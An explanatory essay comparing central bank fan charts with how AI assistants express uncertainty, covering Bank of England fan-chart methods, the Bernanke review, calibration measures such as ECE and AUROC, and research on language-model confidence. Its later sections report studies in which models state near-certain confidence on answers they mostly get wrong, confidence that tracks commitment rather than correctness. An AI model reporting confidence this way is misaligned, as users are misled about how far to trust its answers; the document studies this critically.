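# Lessons from central bank fan charts for how AI assistants should express uncertainty

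## What a fan chart shows and what an AI assistant can be unsure about

A fan chart is a line chart of a forecast with shaded bands that widen over time, each covering a stated share of the probability. Central banks, which set interest rates, use fan charts to publish forecasts of inflation and economic growth with an estimate of how wrong those forecasts could be. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, published its first in February 1996. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, reviewed 25 central banks for *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) and found that almost three quarters published fan charts in 2025.

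AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, pose a similar problem. Some of their answers are wrong, and readers have to decide how far to rely on each one. An assistant can give a bare answer, soften it with "probably", attach a percentage or offer a range. Central banks have made similar choices in public for thirty years, so their experience is a natural place to look for guidance. How much of it applies to assistants depends on what goes into a fan chart and on how the things assistants are unsure about differ from inflation.

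### How the Bank of England builds a fan

Between February 1993 and February 1996 the Bank published its inflation forecast as a line inside a single shaded area. It averaged the size of its forecast errors over the previous ten years and drew the edges of the area that far above and below the line, so inflation should have landed inside a little more than half the time. Britton, Fisher and Whitley wrote in *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 article for the Bank's quarterly bulletin, that the chart encouraged readers to concentrate on the line and on small changes in it, and that readers often mistook the edges of the shaded area for the highest and lowest possible values.

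The fan chart replaced the single area with a probability distribution for each quarter of the forecast. Three numbers determine that distribution: its centre, width and skew. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, agreed on the path it thought most likely, and this became the centre. It is the mode, or peak, of the distribution, and inflation is unlikely to match it exactly. For the width, staff began with the forecast errors of the previous ten years, and the committee then widened or narrowed the fan if it thought the future more or less uncertain than the past. Britton and colleagues warned that forecasters are always tempted to believe the present is unusually uncertain.

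The skew shows whether the forecast is more likely to miss in one direction than the other. In 1997 several British building societies (savings and mortgage lenders) became banks, and their customers received windfalls. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought they were much more likely to spend more than that than less. To quantify such a risk, staff reran the economic model with the alternative assumption, and the committee gave that alternative a probability. For example, if higher spending would add 0.5 percentage points to inflation and the committee gave it a 40% probability, the risk contributed 0.2 points. The sum of these contributions was the gap between the distribution's average and its peak, which determined the skew.

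The Bank used a distribution known as the two-piece normal, which joins two halves of bell curves with different widths at the peak. With μ for the peak, σ for the spread and γ, a number between −1 and 1, for the skew, the probability density at an inflation rate x is

f(x) = A / √(2πσ²) × exp[ −(1 + γ)(x − μ)² / 2σ² ] when x is above μ,

f(x) = A / √(2πσ²) × exp[ −(1 − γ)(x − μ)² / 2σ² ] when x is below μ,

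where A = 2 / [1/√(1 + γ) + 1/√(1 − γ)] keeps the total probability at one. When γ is zero, both lines reduce to the ordinary normal distribution. A negative γ stretches the upper half, a positive one the lower half.

In the symmetric case, if the central value for inflation two years ahead is 3% and the standard deviation, σ, is 1 percentage point, then 30% of the probability lies within about 0.39 points of the centre, from 2.61% to 3.39%. The 60% band extends 0.84 points either way (2.16% to 3.84%), and the 90% band extends 1.64 points (1.36% to 4.64%). Each band is an interval, meaning a lower and an upper value with a stated probability that the true value lies between them. Tripling the probability from 30% to 90% takes more than four times the width. If σ is only 0.3 points for the coming quarter, the 90% interval for that quarter extends about half a point either way. Joining the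 near intervals to the far ones produces the fan.

If the peak stays at 3% but the lower half has a spread of 0.8 points and the upper half 1.2 (σ is then about 0.94 and γ about −0.38), the chance that inflation ends up above the "central" path rises to 60%. The median is 3.25% and the average is 3.32%. In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, Wallis (1999) objected to the Bank's preference for the peak because it understates average inflation when the risks lie upwards. The peak is the best single number only if every miss is equally bad, however large, which Wallis thought unrealistic.

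The Bank of England has changed the bands since 1998. The chart then had a dark central band with 10% of the probability and eight pairs of lighter bands, each pair adding another 10%, which left 10% in the white space outside. By May 2013, according to the chart notes in the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2013), the Bank was drawing coarser bands, with 30% in the central band and 30% in each of two lighter pairs. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report fan charts* (2017) offered "wide bands" and "narrow bands" versions of the same projections. The November charts in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again have 30% bands and cover 90% of the probability, so the symmetric example matches what the Bank draws today.

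It also matches in having no skew to interpret, because the committee no longer uses the skew to express its view of the risks. The width now comes from forecast errors since 2004. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) defended the fan chart but complained that the Bank had mixed statistics about past performance with ad hoc judgement. This complaint is part of a longer dispute over whether fan charts work.

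Fan charts still require some judgement, because somebody must decide which errors count. The Bank of England leaves out errors from the pandemic as exceptional. This choice matters a good deal. When the BIS built fan charts from a standard economic model of the G7 countries, including the pandemic figures made the growth fan much wider. Similarly, in 2013 the committee's fans excluded the more extreme outcomes of a disorderly adjustment in the euro area. A 90% band of this sort therefore gives a 90% probability only if certain disasters do not happen, and readers who skip the notes will not know which ones.

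### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. About 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out to be true, and about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true value. A single outcome is only weak evidence about calibration. If inflation comes in at 5% in the symmetric example, the fan may have been too narrow, or this may be one of the 10% of cases in which a well-calibrated fan misses.

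Checking a fan chart's probabilities therefore takes many forecasts, and central banks have few. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* had only 22 two-year-ahead inflation fans to compare with what happened. In 22 forecasts, inflation should fall outside an accurate 90% interval about twice, and outside an interval that really covers only 80% of outcomes about four times. Chance can easily produce a difference of two, especially because two-year forecasts made a quarter apart are affected by most of the same events.

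A forecaster can also be calibrated and useless. If inflation has stayed between 0% and 10% in nine quarters out of ten, a forecaster could give that range as the 90% interval every quarter. As long as the pattern continues, the range will be right 90% of the time, as often as a good fan chart with an interval 3.3 points wide. But the range is the same in a boom and in a slump, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to fix a mortgage rate. A forecaster could also pass the same test by giving a range too wide to miss in nine forecasts out of ten, and a range too narrow to hit in the tenth.

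Statisticians therefore also want intervals to be sharp, meaning as narrow as calibration allows. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) examined the Bank's fan charts for both properties and found the inflation charts relatively well calibrated and the growth charts less so.

The same problem arises with plain answers. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If it says it is 70% sure of every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. A second assistant also gets 700 right, but it says 90% on 600 questions, of which it gets 540 right, and 40% on the other 400, of which it gets 160 right. It is calibrated too, and its users have a reason to check some answers before others.

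### Four things an assistant can be unsure about

Suppose someone planning a loft conversion first asks an assistant what the work will cost. The assistant is uncertain about a quantity, which it could in principle express as an interval, or as a fan chart if the quantity changes over time. Past and present quantities can be uncertain too. The Bank's fan chart for economic growth covers the past as well as the future, because statisticians revise their figures for years and nobody yet knows exactly how fast the economy grew last spring. Many of the quantities people ask assistants about, such as a distance or a town's population, likewise already have a true value that the assistant may get wrong.

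The next question, whether the house needs planning permission, has a yes-or-no answer, so there are no values in between for a band to cover. A better format is a single probability that the claim is true, given as a number or a word such as "likely". A fan chart contains probabilities of this kind but doesn't show them directly. In the symmetric example, the chance that inflation exceeds a 2% target is 84%, which few readers could work out from the shading. In 2013 the Bank of England printed a separate chart of the probability that inflation would exceed the target, and drew it as a strip 5 percentage points wide because the probability was itself uncertain. An assistant could also give a range ("between 65% and 70% sure"), but probably few homeowners would act differently because of the extra detail.

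The homeowner may also ask how things will go if the neighbours object. This uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and a single range can mislead badly. Say the project takes about four months without an objection and about fourteen with one, and the two cases are equally likely. The average is nine months, but the project is unlikely to take that long in one case or that little in the other. The BIS matches fan charts to general uncertainty, the ordinary unpredictability of the future, and scenarios to specific uncertainty, which comes from an identifiable risk. A scenario describes one way events could unfold, conditional on stated assumptions. The BIS gives 2020 as an example of a split outlook, when much depended on whether a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive in time.

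Britton and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and allowed that the Bank might one day choose a distribution with two peaks, but the two-piece normal has only one. The Bank now prints scenarios beside the fan instead. In November 2026 its central projection put inflation at 4.0% at the end of 2027, against 5.5% in a scenario with persistently higher energy prices and 3.6% in one with weaker demand. Scenarios lack a baseline probability distribution, as Taylor pointed out, so readers still can't tell which outcome is more likely.

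Finally, the assistant writes out a full plan containing ten factual claims. If each has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Neither figure is much use by itself. Someone who sees only "35%" may throw away a plan that is nine-tenths sound, while "90%" gives no indication of where the mistake might be. It would be better for the assistant to mark each doubtful part, or at least name the weakest ones in a sentence. A fan chart has no equivalent, and the nearest thing in a central bank's report is the written discussion of risks, which lists where the forecast could go wrong.

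### Where the comparison with a central bank breaks down

A central bank makes a small number of forecasts slowly, all about one economy. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed forecasting at the Bank of England in 2024 and described a quarterly process that starts in earnest about six weeks before the policy meeting. An AI assistant answers millions of unrelated questions, each within seconds or minutes, and no committee reviews the answers and asks for wider uncertainty ranges.

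The larger difference is that the Bank can set the width of its fan from its past errors in forecasting the same variable the same distance ahead. It publishes studies of those errors, most recently the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (Bank of England, 2026). Nobody has a record of the assistant's past errors on the cost of this particular loft. Its developer can test it on thousands of questions with known answers, a far better sample than 22 fan charts, but users will ask different questions. An assistant that does well on law exams may do badly on the planning rules of one town. So its model confidence, meaning its estimate of how likely a given answer is to be correct, has to come largely from the model itself, and getting a figure worth reporting is a separate problem.

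Users also can't easily tell when an assistant's stated confidence is inaccurate. Official statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and journalists compare it with the forecast. A person who asks an assistant about planning permission may not find out for years that the answer was wrong, if they ever do. Even a user who checks every answer sees too few of any one kind to tell whether the assistant is right 90% of the time or 80%.

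People who follow the Bank see the same kind of chart, with the same shading and explanatory note, four times a year, so they can learn to read it. Assistants mostly reply in text, to someone who may read the sentence once. But an assistant, unlike a printed chart, can ask what the answer is for and give the homeowner a budget ceiling instead of a distribution.

Central banks also have good reason to want people's own forecasts to stay close to theirs, because inflation returns to target more easily when the public expects it to. If a way of presenting uncertainty makes people follow the forecast more closely, a central bank can usually count that as a success. An assistant's estimate of a builder's bill has no such effect on the bill, so following it more closely helps users only if it is right. A format that made users follow wrong answers as closely as right ones would do harm.

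## What central banks found in thirty years of publishing fan charts

The Bank of England has published its inflation fan chart almost without a break since February 1996. In May 2020, at the start of the pandemic, it replaced its central forecast and fan with a single "illustrative scenario". In April 2026, after conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, it published three scenarios with no central forecast or fan. It resumed the chart both times. It has also kept the chart despite promising in 2024 to act on a formal recommendation to abolish it.

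### Who publishes fan charts

The BIS reviewed the policy statements and reports of 25 central banks for 2006, 2012, 2019 and 2025. The use of fan charts spread steadily up to 2019 and has declined only slightly since. (The BIS dates the first one to 1993, apparently counting the single shaded area that the Bank of England used before 1996.) The material that central banks published alongside fan charts changed more.

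| What the central bank publishes | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan charts | about 75% (2019) | almost 75% |
| Scenarios with numbers | about 25% (before the pandemic) | about 45% |
| Written discussion of risks | about half (2006) | almost 70% |
| Guidance in words about future interest rates | over 55% (2010s) | 20% |

Central banks have mostly added scenarios without dropping fan charts. The shares of these central banks publishing each in 2025 add up to nearly 120%, so at least about a fifth must publish both. Hungary's central bank, the MNB, still publishes fan charts for inflation and growth twelve quarters ahead (*Baseline inflation and GDP projection of the June 2026 Inflation Report*, 2026). Norway's central bank suspended its fan charts after the pandemic. It has since brought them back near the end of its report, in a discussion of past forecast errors, while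 the forecasts at the front are plain lines.

Central banks give less guidance about interest rates than they used to. They often tied the guidance to conditions, such as how the economy developed, but the BIS says the public often took it as an unconditional promise. When inflation surged after the pandemic, a bank that had given guidance could either stick to a path that no longer made sense or appear to break its word. An assistant that writes "if the neighbours don't object, expect four months" runs a similar risk, since the homeowner may remember only the four months.

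Bernanke's 2024 review for the Bank of England compared the Bank with six other central banks and found that most of them, including those of Sweden, Canada and New Zealand, published no fan charts at the time. The European Central Bank published symmetrical ones based on its past errors. The BIS notes that its own survey, which covers more banks than other recent ones, shows a smaller decline in their use. These surveys measure how many central banks publish fan charts, not whether the charts help readers. The BIS lists defining and measuring successful communication among the tasks for the future.

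### Bernanke's case for abolition

The eleventh of the twelve recommendations in Bernanke's review for the Bank of England was to eliminate the fan charts. He and his research assistant spent three weeks at the Bank in autumn 2023, and the review drew on about 60 interviews with its staff, its policymakers and outsiders.

His first objection was to how the Bank made its fan charts. He accepted past forecast errors as a defensible starting point for the width, although they don't reflect later changes in the economy or in the forecasting process. He objected to the Monetary Policy Committee's later adjustments. Members rarely changed the width but often changed the skew, and in recent years they had skewed the inflation fan considerably upwards. From what he saw and heard, these adjustments were based on little or no data. The charts' exact-looking probabilities therefore conveyed "a false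 sense of precision".

The committee also had no systematic way to adjust its fan charts together. When high inflation becomes more likely, the odds for growth and unemployment should usually change too. Working out those changes properly would take hundreds of simulations with different combinations of economic shocks, which Bernanke thought impractical. He concluded that readers could learn as much, with less noise, from the record of past forecast errors and a few sentences about current risks.

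He was willing to keep the charts if they taught people how uncertain forecasts are. But most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little even to teach that. He wrote that the public gave the charts little attention and that news reports rarely showed them.

He proposed replacing the fan charts with a regular section on uncertainty. It would show the distribution of the Bank's past errors, explain the recent ones, and describe the main risks in words and sometimes with scenarios. The Bank would also stop publishing average forecasts, which it calculated from the skew.

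There is a strong case against the skew, but a weaker one for replacing it with words, because the same committee writes the words. If members have no data to support the amount of skew, they have none to support "the risks are tilted upwards" either. Using words only makes the problem harder to see, because they give readers no number to check.

### The replies

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses from people who follow the Bank closely, including former committee members and former Bank economists. Even those who wanted to keep the chart tended to concede that it needed improvement. Kate Barker, an independent economist, thought the charts in their current form had probably outlived their usefulness.

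The doubts were about replacing fan charts with scenarios. Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge, so choosing which to publish is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan. Barker added that scenarios are harder to adapt to uncertainty about how a shock that has already happened will feed through the economy. Michael Grady of Aviva Investors called it a backward step to stop quantifying the balance of risks. He wanted the Bank to keep the fan charts and use them to explain its forecast.

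In his reply, Aikman raised the question of accountability. Over a long enough period, anyone can compare a fan chart's bands with what happened, as the Bank used to do routinely. It is much less clear how to do that with a scenario.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* gave a central projection in which inflation peaked at about 3.2% in late 2026. In its "adverse" scenario, with oil around 30% and gas around 60% more expensive than in the central case, inflation peaked at 4.5% in the second quarter of 2027. By November, the Bank expected inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027, higher than the peak in the adverse scenario.

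It is hard to tell whether the July scenario was too mild or the Bank was unlucky. In the July report, the Bank described outcomes worse than the adverse scenario as possible but less likely, without saying how much less. The scenario also depended on assumed energy prices, so a defender can always blame that assumption rather than the forecast. The fan chart in the same report is easier to check. Once statisticians publish the figure for mid-2027, readers can see whether it falls inside the 90% band and add the result to the tally.

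Taylor said in June 2026 that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there," meaning that the Bank's forecasts are just as uncertain without the chart. Publishing only a central line may also suggest more precision than the forecast has, and so damage the Bank's credibility when normal errors follow. Taylor blamed the chart's poor reputation on its inputs, especially central forecasts and skews that were sometimes wrong, and on the lack of a companion tool for discussing extreme events.

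The Bank's choice of scenarios in July supports the first half of this argument. To help choose them, it used a staff method that compares the range they cover with a reference probability distribution. So even with scenarios, the Bank needed something like a fan chart to judge whether they were far enough apart.

Aikman and Barwell quote an unnamed economist who thought the dispute didn't matter. The economist argued that the recent jump in inflation reflected economic judgements, which would have driven policy whether the Bank had used fan charts, scenarios or anything else. That seems right, since a better format can't make a bad estimate good, but it can still show readers how unsure a forecaster is. The same is true of an assistant's answers.

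### What the Bank changed

In April 2024 the Bank of England said it was committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. Two and a half years later, its quarterly report still has fan charts, but they no longer include the committee's judgement. The Bank now leaves out the forecast errors of 2020, which it used to give less weight. The committee uses scenarios to show which way the risks lean. In July, inflation peaked at 4.5% in the adverse scenario and 3.0% in the milder one, against 3.2% in the central projection, so the larger risk was on the upside.

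Bernanke suggested replacing the fan chart with a figure showing the distribution of past forecast errors. The Bank now does something close to this, drawing that distribution around its central projection.

The central projection has also lost some of its standing. The committee used to present it as its best collective judgement, but the Bank of England now describes it as a reasonable baseline that a majority of members support. The Bank reformatted the whole report in November 2025. Taylor lists streamlined policy statements, paragraphs by individual committee members and the use of scenarios among the visible changes since the review.

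### Were the bands wrong?

People arguing about fan charts tend to conflate three complaints: the bands were wrong, they were too wide to use, and nobody looked at them. Each complaint needs different evidence. If a chart is accurate but ignored, a better formula for the width of its bands won't make people look at it.

Aikman and colleagues found that the Bank's fan charts were more accurate for inflation than for growth. They also compared the fans with quantile regressions, which estimate the edges of the distribution directly from current conditions. For instance, a regression might estimate the inflation rate that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded, given today's oil price. The comparison was in "pseudo real time", meaning that the estimates for each date used only earlier data. The regressions beat the fans on some measures, especially in the tails, where the extreme outcomes are.

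They also found that inflation expectations, oil prices and spare capacity in the economy all affected the risk of very high inflation. Tight financial conditions made very weak growth more likely in the near term, and global credit growth affected that risk further ahead.

Bernanke was right that the committee's adjustments lacked evidence, and removing them solved that problem. But if uncertainty varies with conditions that economists can measure, the Bank's current fan chart, which is based only on average past errors, leaves out useful information. The Bank might have done better to replace the committee's judgement with a statistical estimate than to remove it. An AI assistant that quotes only its average accuracy on tax questions similarly leaves out information about how uncertain a particular answer is.

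The very large errors of 2021 to 2023 are weaker evidence about the bands than one might expect. In its evaluation, the Bank compared inflation in late 2022 with its August 2021 forecast and, as Taylor reports, attributed much of the error to energy prices and other global factors. Bernanke compared forecasts from seven central banks since 2015 and found that all had become much less accurate, with the Bank of England generally in the middle. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) concluded that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. But these findings concern the central line, and if every forecaster missed by a wide margin at the same time, all their bands may have been too narrow.

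A fan can also have the right width and the wrong centre. The Bank's forecast depends on assumptions that the committee doesn't choose, including announced government policy and the path of interest rates implied by financial markets. Bernanke gives three cases in which this caused trouble:

- In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's furlough scheme, which subsidised wages during the pandemic, would end on schedule. Most people expected an extension.
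- In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government would do nothing about household energy bills, which hardly anyone believed.
- In November 2022 it forecast another long recession, largely because markets expected higher interest rates than the committee probably did. The Governor told reporters that the Bank's own view was closer to an alternative forecast with constant rates.

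Anyone who read those fans as the probabilities the committee actually believed was mistaken, and recalculating their width would not have helped. The Bank did state its assumptions, but much of the audience saw only the headline. AI assistants can easily mislead people in the same way. A cost estimate for a loft conversion might assume that the roof is high enough, and if it isn't, even a carefully calculated range is useless. An assistant should base its main answer on the assumptions it thinks most likely, and when it has to assume something doubtful, it should say so in the same sentence as the number.

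### Were the bands too wide to use?

The BIS warns that a fan can be so wide that it weakens the central bank's message and makes people question the bank's ability to forecast. Bernanke also criticized fan charts, but he considered their width one of their strengths because it showed dramatically how uncertain economic forecasts are.

A central bank might understandably be uncomfortable publishing a wide fan, though. In the earlier example of a 3% forecast, the 90% band ran from 1.36% to 4.64%. That includes inflation below the Bank's 2% target and inflation at more than twice the target, which call for opposite decisions about interest rates. But if the band is calibrated, its width reflects how uncertain the forecaster is, and narrowing it to protect the forecaster's reputation would mislead people. The BIS offers no evidence that readers find wide fans useless.

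Central banks have tried to work around the width of their fans. Leaving out the pandemic errors makes the fan narrower, and moving the chart to the back of the report, as Norway's central bank did, makes the width less noticeable, but neither gives readers new information.

Explaining why a fan chart is wide helps readers know what to watch for. The BIS gives the example of 2021 and 2022, when the main question about inflation was whether it would fade by itself, persist, or set off a spiral of rising wages and prices. Someone who knew about these three possibilities could watch wages to learn which was happening.

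An assistant has an advantage over a central bank because it can often reduce the uncertainty by asking the user a question. Suppose it estimates that a loft conversion will cost £40,000 to £90,000, and most of the spread depends on whether the builder has to raise the roof. That range looks useless to a homeowner with a budget of £60,000. The assistant could ask how high the loft is and then give a narrower range, or give a range for each case if the homeowner doesn't know. It should not quote £55,000 to £75,000 just to sound more competent.

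### Did anybody look?

Bernanke's claim that the public ignored fan charts is plausible, but his evidence comes from interviews with journalists and people in financial markets. They are well placed to report what newspapers print, but less so to judge what ordinary readers would make of a fan chart in a newspaper.

The claim is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sushil Wadhwani, another contributor to Aikman and Barwell's collection, observed that only a tiny fraction of the British population reads the Bank's publications. If so, the public ignores the fan charts along with the rest of the report, and would ignore a section on scenarios too. In the July 2026 report the fan charts are on page 82, where almost any chart would get little attention from the public.

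The Bank had tried to reach more people in 2017 by adding a short illustrated summary in plain language. Haldane and McMahon reported encouraging results for the new summary in 2018. In an online experiment published in 2019, Bholat and colleagues gave a representative sample of the UK public different summaries of the Bank's inflation report. People understood the illustrated summary better than the traditional one, and understanding and trust improved further when the text related the economics to their own lives. So inattention is at least partly a problem of how the Bank writes, which it can fix. However, these experiments tested whether people understood the Bank's main messages, not whether they understood a fan chart. The people in the online study were also given the summaries to read, so the results are little evidence of whether they would look for them themselves.

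Bernanke made a similar complaint about the summary the Bank issues with each interest rate decision. The summary averaged 920 words over four meetings up to November 2023, compared with about 420 for the six other central banks. He recommended cutting the numbers or replacing them with briefer verbal descriptions. The summary for November 2026 is about 250 words and much easier to read.

But it still contains a forecast that inflation should rise to around 5% by the middle of next year and then fall, with no range or probability. The older, longer version described the committee's view of the risks and sometimes gave an average forecast as well as the most likely one. Readers now get the central number more quickly, but have to go to the full report to find out how wrong it could be.

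Designers of AI assistants also have to decide where the assistant should state its uncertainty. If it gives the cost of the loft in its first sentence but puts the range behind a link, or relies on a general warning at the bottom of the screen, many users will probably never see the range. The safest place for the range is in the same sentence as the cost.

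## Getting a confidence estimate that is worth reporting

Stating the range in the same sentence as the cost doesn't help if the range is wrong. Unlike the Bank of England, an assistant has no record of its past errors on the question at hand, so most attempts to measure its confidence start with the model itself.

### Reading confidence off a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the homeowner's question has two options, A for "permission needed" and B for "not needed", and the model gives B a probability of 0.8. A developer can treat this number, which the model already computes to write its answer, as the model's confidence in B.

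Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "No", "you won't need it" and "this counts as permitted development" are all the same answer and split the probability between them, so a low probability for one wording may not mean a low probability for the answer. Many commercial services also hide these probabilities from outsiders. The training that turns a model into an assistant can distort them. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions were close to calibrated after its initial training on text, but much less so after the later stages.

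Another approach is to ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and count how often it gives each answer. If it answers seven times that no permission is needed, the confidence is 70%. A second program usually has to decide which answers mean the same thing. The method requires ten answers instead of one, and it measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that has learned an out-of-date planning rule may well repeat it all ten times.

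The simplest method that works with any assistant is to ask it how sure it is, from 0 to 100. But the model generates this number the same way it generates other text, so there is no guarantee that it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had four models answer two tests of hard multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. On one test, every model got fewer than half of the questions right, yet Google's Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time.

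### Checking the number against the answers

The standard check sorts answers by stated confidence and compares each group with the share that turned out right. Here is an invented assistant that has answered 200 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 64 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
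| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − stated confidence|

That gives 0.4 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 10 percentage points. The assistant's average confidence is 77% and it is right 69% of the time, a difference of only 8 points, because the underconfidence in the bottom row offsets some of the overconfidence at the top. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps, so they don't cancel. The gap in the bottom row may be luck, since a forecaster with a well-calibrated 30% would get six of those 20 right on average, and eight is well within chance. The gap in the top row is too large to be luck, since a well-calibrated 95% would have produced about 76 right answers and the assistant got 64.

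An assistant that said 69% every time would have an ECE of zero here, even though its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The assistant in the table scores about 0.65.

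Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used both measures to compare methods on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were difficult for models of the time. They also scored the confidence implied by each answer's wording, using a small model they trained on people's ratings of hedged sentences. Readers differ a good deal over what such words mean, however. Each cell gives the ECE in percentage points, then the AUROC.

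| Model | Plain answer | Told to hedge if unsure | Stated number | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48 / 0.76 | 34 / 0.81 | 29 / 0.81 | 26 / 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66 / 0.47 | 63 / 0.56 | 56 / 0.73 | 34 / 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 47 / 0.50 | 47 / 0.53 | 43 / 0.72 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 / 0.62 | 20 / 0.82 | 49 / 0.49 | not tested |

Claude Sonnet 4's percentages did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, but its hedges did so fairly well when the instructions asked for them. GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern. Repeated answers did best on average across the models Tao and colleagues tested. These are 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but the differences between them are a reason not to rely on one method for every model.

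The errors are this large partly because the questions are hard. GPT-5-mini got about 20% of SimpleQA right and nearly 60% of an easier set, and the ECE of its plain answers was 48 points on SimpleQA but 25 on the easier set. Users therefore learn very little from a calibration figure if the developer doesn't name the questions behind it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models, and those errors also varied a great deal with the subject and the conversation.

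### Training a model to give better numbers

If training rewards a model with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the model gains nothing by saying 70% instead of 100%. A squared penalty changes this. When an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states a confidence p, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and it is smallest when p equals q. With q at 0.7, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 100% costs 0.30, so over thousands of questions the honest figure pays best.

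Band and colleagues took a similar idea further in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B to write whole paragraphs with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A simulated reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to the answers to related questions, and the model's reward was higher when those probabilities were more accurate. Readers' forecasts were better calibrated than with models tuned only for factual accuracy, at about the same level of accuracy. Llama 2 7B is small by today's standards, but the reward is well chosen because it depends on what the reader ends up believing, which is what matters to the homeowner.

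Tao and colleagues used a method that needs less computing power and ran it on two consumer graphics cards. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each of 200 questions ten times, converted the agreement among its answers into five levels of confidence, and trained the model on sentences hedged to match those levels. On the easier question set, the ECE of its ordinary answers fell from 44 points to 28 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the ECE fell only from 78 to 76. Because this training treats agreement as confidence, the model also learns to sound sure of mistakes it makes consistently.

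Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" by rewarding it directly for doing so. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward matters, because a model rewarded too much for abstaining has little incentive to attempt hard questions.

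### Confidence that does not track correctness

Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, tested what a model's stated confidence predicts. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, not mentioned in the first, it saw its own answer and chose either to show it to a fictitious user or to replace it with "I don't know". If stated confidence estimates correctness, it should predict that choice only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

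The models' stated confidence predicted whether they stood by their answers much better than whether those answers were correct. Across eight models, four benchmarks and several ways of asking, the AUROC was 0.16 higher on average for standing by an answer than for correctness. Models that reasoned at length showed the same gap as those that didn't. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap.

Confidence could predict withholding well simply because the model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some cutoff. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four non-reasoning models by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right (0.49). A stated confidence of 90% from one of these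 models is therefore closer to a sign that the model will stand by its answer than to an estimate that nine in ten such answers are right.

Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in the non-reasoning models, but stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons on reasoning models, so token probabilities aren't the best choice for every assistant. Kumaran attributes this to a reasoning model's uncertainty being spread over the whole chain of reasoning, so that the probability of the final token captures only a little of it.

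A developer can't fully fix this by relabelling the confidence levels either. If answers marked 95% are right 80% of the time, the assistant can report 80% instead, which lowers the expected calibration error (ECE). But relabelling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does.

### Wording that does not track confidence

An assistant can also have a sensible internal estimate and fail to express it. If repeated sampling puts the planning answer at 60% and the assistant writes "You don't need permission", a better estimate wouldn't help, because the sentence leaves out the uncertainty. Conversely, an assistant that is 95% sure of an obsolete rule and writes "almost certainly" expresses its estimate faithfully but still misleads the homeowner.

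Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured faithful expression in seven models on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. They split each model's written reasoning into steps and gave each step a score for how decisive it sounded, D, and another for internal confidence, C, both between 0 and 1. Faithfulness is

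F = 1 − |D − C|

so a step that sounds 0.9 sure with an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7. Another AI model judged decisiveness, and on short texts its scores agreed closely with people's.

A model's wording can match its internal confidence tolerably well even when that confidence is wrong, as the results for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 show. The model got 76% of the legal questions right but 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert test. Its answers sounded about equally decisive on both (0.67 and 0.68), and its internal confidence was also about the same, so its faithfulness scores hardly differed.

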